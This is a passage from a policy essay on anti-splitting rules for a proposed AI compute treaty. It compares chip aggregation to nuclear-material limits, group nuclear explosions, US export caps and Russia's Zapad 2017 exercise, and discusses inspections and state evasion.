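- 20 tonnes of depleted uranium at or below 0.5 percent
- 20 tonnes of thorium

The agency's board can raise these limits for all states. The limits are the same however many laboratories share the material, and they apply at all times, so nobody has to choose a look-back window.

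The 1-kilogram limit uses a weighted count, much as a compute treaty converts chips to H100-equivalents. The state multiplies the weight of uranium by its enrichment if the enrichment is 20 percent or more, and by five times the square of the enrichment if it is lower. Two kilograms at 50 percent would use up the whole allowance, as would 80 kilograms at 5 percent.

Under the 1997 protocol, a state must still report the quantity, use and location of exempted material. INFCIRC/153 also provides for safeguards to apply again if exempted material is stored or processed together with safeguarded material. Likewise, an exempt server that moves into a declared data hall should count towards the hall's total.

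A state whose nuclear material stays within the paragraph 37 limits can sign a Small Quantities Protocol, which suspends most of the detailed safeguards rules, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2024). A compute treaty could similarly exempt countries with few chips from most of its detailed rules. But a foreign developer could then place a small cluster in each of several exempt countries, so those countries should still report their chip totals.

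### Explosions that count as one

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons. They had to define a single test, because a country could otherwise set off several devices side by side and apply the limit to each. The treaty's protocol counts explosions as one test, and adds their yields together, if they take place within a tenth of a second and within a circle two kilometres across.

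The *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976) covers explosions outside the weapons test sites. It also limits each explosion to 150 kilotons, but it defines a "group explosion" much more broadly. Explosions form a group if each follows the last within five seconds and straight lines of no more than 40 kilometres each can connect all the devices. Five 100-kiloton devices in a row, each 40 kilometres and five seconds from the next, would form one group 160 kilometres long with a total yield of 500 kilotons.

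A group of explosions may exceed 150 kilotons in total only if the other country can identify each explosion and determine its yield. No group may exceed 1,500 kilotons.

The treaty doesn't explain these distances and intervals, but they fit the speed of seismic waves. The waves travel through rock at roughly six to eight kilometres a second, so they cover 40 kilometres in about five to seven seconds. Explosions closer together than that can send overlapping signals to distant stations, so an observer abroad may not be able to tell one large blast from several small ones.

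The countries therefore agreed to place instruments closer to the explosions. When a group of explosions has a combined yield above 150 kilotons, the observing country can set up a local seismic network to count them and measure each shock wave on site to calculate the yield. The country carrying out the explosions must also give the planned intervals between them to within a tenth of a second.

Pieces count together when the other side can't tell them apart, and a party that wants a larger total has to make them distinguishable. A compute treaty could likewise count sites already suspected of working together as one, unless the operator gave inspectors job records showing that they ran separately.

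Deciding which chips to add up is hard because neither distance nor time provides a clear boundary. Light in an optical fibre covers 40 kilometres in about 0.2 milliseconds and 10,000 kilometres in about 50. Even the longer delay barely slows training with low-bandwidth methods, because the sites synchronise only occasionally. A developer can also pause training and resume it months later.

Under the assumptions in Scher and colleagues' draft, about 130 H100s could reach the banned training level in the 90 days between two updates of a state's register, if splitting them up wasted no compute. Nine rooms of 15 H100s each would be enough. Almost any country with several research universities would have more than 130, so a national total should be compulsory for every state, not only for those above some threshold.

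This calculation still doesn't determine which chips should be counted together. The uranium rule counts together whatever is inside one country's borders. A border has no more physical significance for computing than a 40-kilometre line does, but a treaty makes each government responsible for its own territory, and customs officers already record what crosses the border.

### Chip limits for whole countries

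The United States has written two rules that add up chips by country. The first was the AI Diffusion Rule's country allocation of 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s, for most countries outside a group of close allies. According to the eCFR, officials would presume approval of licence applications up to that amount and follow a policy of denial beyond it. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted companies in these countries to be able to develop any model short of the most advanced. Governments that gave the United States certain assurances could double their allocation.

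The count left out a great deal:

- It started in 2025, so chips that a country already had didn't count.
- Orders under the 1,700-chip exception for small quantities did not use up the allocation, as the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains.
- Companies that met certain security standards had separate allowances, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). One type of approval let a company buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years.
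- Shipments under an exception for manufacturing and storage didn't count either, as the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) notes.

The second omission made splitting easy. Thirty unrelated companies in one country could each have ordered 1,700 H100s, for a total of 51,000. That is more than the country's whole allocation, but none of these orders would have counted against it. The uranium rule has a middle tier that adds up holdings like these, which are too small to report individually but large in total.

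The allocations were never tested in practice because the Commerce Department gave up enforcing the rule before companies had to comply. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a May decision by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect because the department had not completed its repeal. *BIS Export Controls* (2026), by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, described the same situation in mid-year. The export rule of November 2026 removed most of the framework, presumably including the allocations.

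The second rule caps exports relative to US supply. Since January 2026, exporters have been able to seek case-by-case review for sales to China and Macau of chips such as NVIDIA's H200, instead of facing a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists the conditions, including that the total computing power of a product exported to China and Macau be no more than half of what customers in the United States have received for use there. The US total covers the period from the product's first commercial shipment to the date of the application.

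If American customers had received a million units of a chip, up to 500,000 could go to China and Macau. Dividing an order among a hundred Chinese buyers wouldn't raise this limit, because the condition covers all the product's exports to those destinations, regardless of buyer or order size. A manufacturer also couldn't get a separate allowance by designing a chip only for China, because the limit is half the chip's American sales, and it would have none.

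But the amount the ratio permits grows with American sales and is separate for each product, so China has no fixed ceiling. The amount may also be hard to calculate, because the condition doesn't say that only the applicant's own exports count, and a server company that resells the chips may not know what others have shipped.

### Three thousand rooms

A country could have 3,000 server rooms that each hold 16 H100-equivalents. The draft by Scher and colleagues covers sets of more than 16, so no single room would be declarable, although together they would hold 48,000. That is about 760 million TPP, nearly as much as the United States would have allocated to a whole country. On the draft's assumptions, 48,000 H100s could reach the banned training level in about six hours. If splitting wasted 90 percent of their capacity, they would need about two and a half days.

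The rooms would become one covered cluster if they worked on the same job, but an inspector would first have to know that they existed. A clause modelled on the uranium rule would supply that information:

> Each party declares every site that holds more than 16 H100-equivalents. Every 90 days, it also reports the number and combined capacity of all other sites that hold more than one H100-equivalent, even if these figures are zero or have not changed. With each report, the party states how much capacity it has produced, imported, exported and destroyed since the last one. The technical body may ask for the address, owner and user of any site included in the total. The party answers within seven days, and inspectors may then visit the site.

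The floor of one H100-equivalent in paragraph 2 keeps most home computers out of the count. Someone could still keep chips out of the total by placing only one at each site, but hiding 48,000 H100s would then take 48,000 sites instead of 3,000.

To calculate the total, a government would need every small site to submit a short report giving its address and chip count. Unless national law required these reports, the government could include only the sites it happened to know about. National totals under the Chemical Weapons Convention have the same weakness. The 1997 protocol does not require detailed accounting of small uranium stores, and a compute treaty could likewise omit detailed record-keeping rules for small sites.

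For the 3,000 rooms, the report would show 48,000 H100-equivalents at 3,000 sites, an average of 16 per site. Since no site in this group may hold more than 16, every room must be exactly at the limit. One room with two standard servers is unremarkable, but in a country of ordinary laboratories and small companies, many sites would hold fewer chips. The uranium rule doesn't require states to report the number of stores, so it offers no such clue to splitting.

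Paragraph 3 provides a second way to calculate the total. In this example the country starts with 500,000 H100-equivalents, produces none, imports 100,000, exports 20,000 and destroys 10,000:

| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Expected holdings | 570,000 |
| Declared sites | 510,000 |
| Smaller sites in the national total | 48,000 |
| Not accounted for | 12,000 |

The last 12,000 might be at single-chip sites, in transit or missing. If the government had overlooked the 3,000 rooms, the gap would be 60,000, and the technical body would have good reason to ask about it. (A government that was hiding the rooms itself could falsify the trade figures too.)

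Neither calculation shows where the rooms are or whether they are related. One developer might control all 3,000, or they might belong to 3,000 clinics and engineering firms. A company that kept 1,600 chips in each of 30 countries would also have 48,000, but would add only 1,600 to each national total. Even if the technical body added up the national totals, it couldn't separate that company's chips from everyone else's.

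Paragraph 4 is therefore essential, because inspectors need a list of sites to draw a random sample. If a single developer ran 300 of the 3,000 rooms, a sample of 30 would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. The inspectors would still have to recognise that room as the developer's from its payments, staff or login records. An honest government should be able to send the list within seven days, since it must already have one to count the sites.

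## When the state itself does the splitting

A government that is hiding chips can leave some of its small sites off the list it sends inspectors, and nobody inside the country is likely to charge it with an offence.

The model clause against splitting works on a firm because the firm doesn't control the people who enforce it. Take the AI firm that divided 40 H100s among three halls a week before its reporting date. A prosecutor who doesn't work for the firm can charge it. The law can force its landlord, its bank and its network supplier to hand over records. A judge decides whether to believe its explanation, and the fine can be twice what the chips cost. If a defence ministry owned the 40 chips, each of these would fail:

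- **Prosecutor.** The prosecutor answers to the same government, which can tell the office to leave the ministry alone.
- **Records.** The ministry can classify its contracts, and the officials who keep the chip register can omit the chips or enter them under other names.
- **Courts.** A judge can rule only on cases that somebody brings, using evidence that the government releases.
- **Penalty.** Fines under the clause go to the general budget, so the government would be paying itself. Even a real loss of $2.5 million would matter little to a state that expected a military advantage.

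Independent courts, auditors and journalists make it harder for some governments to split their own compute, though secrecy laws limit what they can learn. A government can also cheat without owning any chips, by telling a company to split its holdings or by ignoring a company that does.

### What treaty law offers instead

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the general rules for treaties between states. China is a party. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, although the US government accepts many of its provisions as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

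Article 26 requires parties to perform their treaties in good faith. Under Article 27, a party can't use its own law as an excuse for failing to perform. A government therefore couldn't argue that its secrecy act forbids it to list military chips, or that its company register treats ten state firms as unrelated. Under Article 31, a treaty must be read in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose.

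Suppose a ministry buys 480 H100s under one contract and puts 16 in each of 30 barracks, under a treaty that covers sets of more than 16. Other parties could argue that counting each barracks separately defeats the treaty's purpose. The ministry could reply that the parties chose 16 as the limit and that it has stayed within it. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty's purpose guides how its wording is read but can't replace that wording, so the ministry might win. An express rule on splitting is therefore safer than relying on good faith.

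Article 60 covers material breach, which means rejecting the treaty outright or violating a provision essential to its purpose. If one party to a multilateral treaty commits such a breach, the others can suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement. A party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any other party can suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes every party's position, as secret AI training by one state probably would.

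Suspending the treaty is an awkward remedy when the treaty limits AI training, because it frees the other parties to train as well. It is also too slow, since a party must normally give three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency, and a hidden stock of 48,000 H100s could reach the banned training level within hours.

Narrower responses may work better. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, the coalition would restrict exports of chips and chipmaking inputs, apply sanctions and visa bans, and disrupt dangerous AI development if necessary. Withholding chips also makes further cheating harder.

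An accuser may also have to show that the state is responsible for what a company did. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001) attribute to a state the acts of its own organs, including ministries, armies and provincial governments. They also attribute to it the acts of private parties that act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The test for control is strict. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that financing and equipping the Contra rebels in Nicaragua didn't make the United States responsible for everything they did. A state's ownership of a company isn't normally enough to attribute the company's acts to it either.

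Whether a state-owned firm counts as part of the state matters less at home, because the draft treaty also forbids a state to permit banned training by others in its jurisdiction. When the chips are abroad, it could decide whether the state has broken the treaty. If the firm kept 15 H100s in each of 30 foreign countries, its government could call the chips a commercial matter, and each host country would see only 15. A treaty can settle the question in advance by presuming that a state and the companies it owns form one group.

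### A troop threshold and a single command

The closest precedent for splitting by a state involves military exercises. The Vienna Document (unrelated to the Vienna Convention) is a set of measures to build trust between the armed forces of the 57 countries in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). It requires advance notice of large military exercises and lets other members observe the largest. According to The Strategist's *Zapad 2017*, it is a political agreement and not a treaty, so Article 60 of the Vienna Convention doesn't apply to it.

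The 1999 edition (OSCE 2005) requires a country to give 42 days' notice of an exercise with at least 9,000 troops. The country must also invite observers from every other member if the exercise reaches 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces. The 2011 edition, which applied to the exercises below, kept these numbers.

The definition of an exercise contains the aggregation rule, which counts land forces together when they take part in "the same exercise activity conducted under a single operational command". This is a control test, but the state being tested draws up its own chain of command, a weakness that company law has to a lesser degree. Two neighbouring exercises of 10,000 troops each need observers if one general commands both, but apparently not if each has its own commander.

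The document also counts the troops present at any one time, so a country can rotate a much larger force through an exercise. Exercises that begin without warning to the troops are exempt from the 42 days' notice and need observers only if they last more than 72 hours.

In *Beyond Zapad 2017*, former US diplomat Litzenberger (2017) describes Russia using all of these features. It held simultaneous exercises near each other and said they were under separate commands. After Russia's Kavkaz exercise in 2016, the state news agency TASS reported that more than 120,000 soldiers and civilians had taken part, but never more than 12,500 at once in the southern area. A no-notice exercise with 150,000 troops in February 2014 masked the occupation of Crimea.

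NATO officials told Litzenberger that Russia had declared fewer than 13,000 troops for every exercise since 1991. The OSCE had no record of Russia hosting observers for an exercise above that level. In 2017, by contrast, Western countries admitted observers to Saber Guardian, a US-led exercise with about 25,000 troops.

### Zapad 2017

Russia and Belarus held the Zapad ("West") exercise from 14 to 20 September 2017. They declared 12,700 troops. Oxford Analytica's *Russian war games may alarm but have limited scope* (2017) breaks this down into 7,200 Belarusians, 3,000 Russians in Belarus and 2,500 Russians in Russia. Igor Sutyagin, an analyst at the British defence institute RUSI, lists the declared equipment in the first part of RUSI's *Zapad-2017* (2017). Adding up the figures for the two countries gives:

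| | Declared | Level that requires observers |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 12,700 | 13,000 |
| Tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 430 | 500 |
| Artillery pieces | 200 | 250 |

Sutyagin checked the troop figure against the equipment. The tanks, vehicles and guns declared for Russian territory matched two regiments and a reconnaissance battalion with a combined strength of about 4,700 soldiers, not 2,500. This correction alone raised the total to 14,900. Sutyagin then added units that Russia hadn't announced and an estimate, based on railway bookings, of how many more troops could reach Belarus, which brought the total to between 65,000 and 70,000.

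Other estimates varied widely:

| Source | Timing | Troops |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and Belarus | Before | 12,700 |
| Sutyagin | Before | 65,000–70,000 |
| Polish General Staff | Before | About 100,000 |
| Lithuania | Before | 140,000 |
| Ukraine | Before | 240,000 |
| Sutyagin | After | About 48,000 |
| Kofman | After | No more than about 45,000 |
| NATO | After | 60,000–70,000 |

The highest troop figures for the Zapad 2017 exercise look wrong. Military analyst Kofman (2017), in *What actually happened during Zapad 2017*, knew of no credible source for 100,000 troops. Giles (2018), in *Russia Hit Multiple Targets with Zapad-2017*, points out that senior NATO officials kept repeating that number without visible evidence, even as it became clear that the exercise had been much smaller. Kofman's figure differs from Sutyagin's later one mainly because Kofman left out about 3,000 troops exercising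 on Sakhalin, in Russia's far east.

But the sceptics didn't show that the official number was right. According to the later RUSI count that Giles and Kofman both cite, about 23,000 troops were active in the areas officially set aside for Zapad, which is well above 13,000 even without the exercises elsewhere in Russia.

### Was it one exercise?

Russia maintained that it had followed the rules. TASS's *West-2017 military drills purely defensive* (2017) explained that 12,700 troops was below the threshold of 13,000, so Russia didn't have to invite observers. Deputy defence minister Alexander Fomin told Russian television that "we have not hidden a single exercise", according to Interfax's *Zapad 2017 exercise is not aggression* (2017). On this view, the other exercises that month were not part of Zapad.

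NATO (2017) published the opposite view, that Russia had divided one large exercise into pieces small enough to escape the Vienna Document. Its article cites the head of the Russian army, who said afterwards that Russia had "displayed only part of the exercise". In the second part of the RUSI piece, Sutyagin adds that the commander of Russia's airborne troops had publicly said three of his divisions would take part, although Russia hadn't declared them. Sutyagin also says that Russia presented its autumn 2009 manoeuvres as three separate exercises.

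NATO's list of Russia's main yearly exercises from 2008 to 2017 includes six in the western and southern military districts, and Russia announced between 8,000 and 12,700 troops for each. Four took place in the central and eastern districts, which NATO describes as outside the Vienna Document's reach, and Russia announced between 20,000 and 100,000 troops for three of them. Compared with the exercises outside the zone, those inside it show the kind of bunching that an auditor would look for among chip holders. This suggests that the threshold shaped the numbers, but it can't prove what happened in any one year.

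The evidence on command is mixed. Kofman describes the Russian General Staff setting up a 600 km battle space under a single joint command, which fits the Vienna Document's wording. But Kofman also thinks it debatable which drills were part of Zapad and which only coincided with it, since Russia holds annual checks at that time of year. Giles goes further, arguing that an outsider who hasn't seen the plans can't tell which activities belong together, and that counting all simultaneous NATO exercises as one would lead to a false conclusion about NATO too.

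Russia probably exceeded 13,000 troops in a single exercise, but nobody outside the Russian command proved it. After the exercise, RUSI's *Formations and Units involved in ‘Zapad-2017’ Russian-Belarussian strategic exercises* called it only a possible violation.

Four years later, Russia supplied both numbers itself. In *On the outcome of the “Zapad-2021” exercise in September 2021* (2021), the Delegation of the Russian Federation told the OSCE that Russia had notified no more than 6,400 troops and had fully complied. It also put the total at around 200,000 and said the exercise on Russian territory followed "a single scenario". Troops who share a scenario don't necessarily share a command, and the Vienna Document doesn't count sailors, most airmen or troops beyond the Urals. The 200,000 may also be inflated, since a government that wants to look strong has a reason to count everything it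 can. Still, the total is about 31 times the notified figure because Russia chose what to count in each.

NATO argues that Russia's creation of a separate Northern Fleet district in 2014 made it easier to divide exercises on paper. If a compute treaty grouped chips by "operator", a government could similarly divide its chips among thirty computing agencies with 16 H100s each. The treaty should therefore group chips by facts that a reorganisation doesn't change, such as who paid for them and whose engineers can log in to them.

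### A guided tour is not an inspection

Belarus invited about 90 foreign officials to see parts of the military exercise Zapad 2017. The Helsinki Commission's *Witness to ZAPAD* (2017) describes the visit of one of them, a staff member of a US government agency that monitors OSCE commitments. The guests had a briefing on the first day and saw a live-fire demonstration on the second. The staff member found the visit useful but could do little to check the size of the exercise, because the hosts chose what the guests saw. A government could offer a similar tour of a declared data centre while keeping other chips elsewhere.

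The Vienna Document also gives members the right to inspect an area where they believe a notifiable exercise is taking place. They don't have to prove anything first, and their inspectors can enter within 36 hours of the request. But a country doesn't have to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country, and it can keep inspectors out of sensitive sites. Three inspections are few for an exercise spread across a dozen ranges, and the inspection provisions don't stop a friendly country from using up one of them.

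A country can also postpone an inspection because of events beyond its control. Russia turned away Latvian inspectors, citing COVID-19, according to Akarinohon's encyclopedia entry *Vienna Document*. Latvia's defence ministry remarked that the pandemic hadn't stopped the exercise.

The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012) reported a draft resolution calling for lower thresholds. Ulrich Kühn, an arms-control scholar cited in Arms Control Today, writes that Russia has opposed efforts to tighten the document. A compute treaty should settle its rules on splitting before it takes effect, because a state that benefits from a gap has little reason to close it later.

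### Records that a state can't edit

A government that controls its own register has less power over records kept in other countries. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. If these companies reported every delivery to the treaty's technical body, an importing government couldn't reduce the total by splitting the chips among barracks. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this tracking to work for new chips whatever the treaty's threshold, because it follows individual chips rather than clusters. As a last resort, the treaty's parties could stop production at factories they can't monitor.

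The method is weakest against a state with its own chip industry. Huawei, for example, designs AI chips in China, and the Chinese government has power over the companies that make them. Inspectors would need to be inside those companies' factories as well as the ones in Taiwan. Other countries' records of chipmaking equipment exports would help, since a country that imports enough equipment for a factory can't plausibly claim to make no chips.

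Tracking new chips also does nothing about those that a state hid before the treaty began. Researchers might never trace roughly one million chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten treat that number as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, a limit too high to be reassuring.

### What can be seen from outside

Finding hidden chips depends heavily on how many are in one place. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the visible signs disappear as a site gets smaller:

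| H100-equivalents at one site | Power | What an outside observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

A room with 16 H100s is even smaller. Satellites can observe a state without its permission, but the state can close its airspace to surveillance aircraft and refuse to share electricity records.

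The evidence for a limit near 10,000 H100-equivalents is thin because it comes from one test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, but the sample included only four of those. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might find smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. But they also say that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively conceals them.

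These limits give a cheating state two main options. It could divide 48,000 H100s among 48 buildings of 1,000 each. The buildings would be fairly easy to run and hard to spot, but an inspector who got inside one would find a clear violation. Or it could use 3,000 rooms of 16 each, which would be much harder to run but would look lawful individually. A rule against splitting matters mainly for the second option, because the state could no longer defend the rooms by saying that each one is below the limit.

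### How well would each measure work?

Rahman rates six measures against private evaders and against states, assuming that governments put them into effect:

| Measure | Against firms and other private evaders | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low |
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium |
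| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are one author's judgement, with written reasons but no scoring method. Rahman recommends the last four and rejects bandwidth limits as an extreme burden on everyone else. Rahman rates no measure "high" against states and thinks none would defeat a determined state by itself.

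Of the four measures Rahman recommends, whistleblower programmes lose the most effectiveness against states. One country's reward programme can't easily reach people working on another government's secret project. MIRI is more hopeful because it expects a secret network to need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians. But by Rahman's later estimate, a run just above the treaty's banned level needs only two sites, which a state could staff with a handful of trusted soldiers.

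The "medium" rating for the chip register may be too high. It depends on location checks that many existing chips can't perform, and a government hiding chips would have physical possession of them.

Rahman and others sensibly suggest combining several measures, but the measures' chances of success can't simply be added together, because a government that decides to cheat can weaken several at once by threatening insiders, falsifying its register and delaying inspectors. Foreign production records and satellites are especially valuable because they don't depend on that government's cooperation.

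### Challenge inspections

Under MIRI's proposal, the United States and China, as the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, could order challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to random or suspected sites. Other countries would presumably have to persuade one of the two to act.

Rivals have accepted intrusive visits before. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia each to make up to 18 inspections a year at the other's nuclear facilities. Rahman cites 18 a year as the actual number from 2011 to 2022, but the visits stopped in early 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Inspectors mostly went to bases that the other side had declared, which is easier for a state to accept than a visit to a place it says is empty.

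The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections at undeclared sites. A requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty organisation's executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it. In the Convention's first 25 years, no member requested one. Countries may have feared accusing another country wrongly or facing a request in return.

Inspection procedures need to be faster for chips than for troops. Thirty-six hours is too short to hide an army in the field, but two people with a van could remove 16 H100s in an hour or two. The treaty should let inspectors or cameras watch the exits from the moment of the request, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does once its inspectors reach a site. It should also base the yearly number of challenges on how many chips a country has, instead of copying the Vienna Document's fixed three.

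### Does a clause still help?

A rule against splitting can change what an accuser has to prove, even though it can't force a government to obey. Under the current draft, the operator of a discovered site can deny working with any other site.

Return to the ministry with 16 H100s in each of 30 barracks. Without a rule that adds them together, inspectors could find all 30 and still have to show that the chips were networked or had worked on the same job. The ministry could unplug the cables and delete the logs. Article V of the draft forbids dividing a set to escape the rules, but this ministry never had one set to divide. A clause for states could avoid the problem:

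> AI chips that a party's government directs count as one holding, wherever they are and whoever owns them on paper. A party that fails to declare such a holding above the threshold is in breach, whatever it used the chips for. Chips that a public hospital, university or local authority chose and uses for its own work count separately, if the party has listed them.

Inspectors would then need to find only two of the barracks and show that the ministry ran both, because two rooms hold 32 chips. A foreign dealer's invoice might be enough. The clause does not require proof of motive because a government is unlikely to hand over evidence of why it chose 30 barracks. Paragraph 3 is necessary in countries where the state runs most hospitals and universities.

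The clause adds less if the treaty also requires a state-wide total, because leaving the 480 chips out of that total would already be a breach. The clause would then matter mainly if a government reported the chips but claimed that each room was too small to monitor.

If the Vienna Document had simply added up all of a country's simultaneous exercises, the argument about who commanded what would have been unnecessary, and the estimate of 23,000 troops in the official areas would have been strong evidence of a breach. But that rule would also have grouped the unrelated exercises Giles mentions, so other countries would have had to host more observers.

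Even without a court, proof of a breach gives chip-producing countries a legal reason to stop deliveries and makes it easier for undecided governments to join sanctions. The treaty should let a state cure a first omission by correcting its declaration within, say, 14 days and admitting inspectors. Refusing inspectors or omitting chips again would be a material breach.

### Opening a barracks over two servers

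Governments may refuse an intrusive inspection based on such slight evidence. Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary servers, and somebody who reports seeing them in a barracks could be mistaken or lying. The barracks may hold secrets unrelated to AI, and a rival could use the accusation as a pretext for spying. Koopmanschap and Barten, who studied only technical feasibility, acknowledge that concerns about sovereignty may limit verification before the technology does.

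A treaty can reduce this resistance by having countries ask for an explanation before they seek an inspection. Under the Vienna Document, a country worried about unusual military activity can demand an explanation, and the other has 48 hours to answer. A compute treaty could use the same deadline. It could allow a request for an explanation after a single sighting but reserve inspections for signs that are hard to explain away, such as 480 devices that a foreign supplier delivered to a ministry but whose serial numbers never appeared in the register.

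The host could also limit what inspectors see by covering screens and removing documents first, since inspectors only need to count chips, read serial numbers and look at the cabling. A government that wouldn't let anyone into the barracks could bring the two servers to the gate, though this would prove only that those two existed.

Some governments will still refuse inspection, and the treaty needs a consequence for refusal that doesn't require proof of what was inside. Pausing chip deliveries until inspectors get in would put real pressure on a country that imports its chips, but much less on the United States or China. Either could keep its barracks closed and veto any response by the Executive Council. The other would then have to decide whether to end the treaty over two servers.
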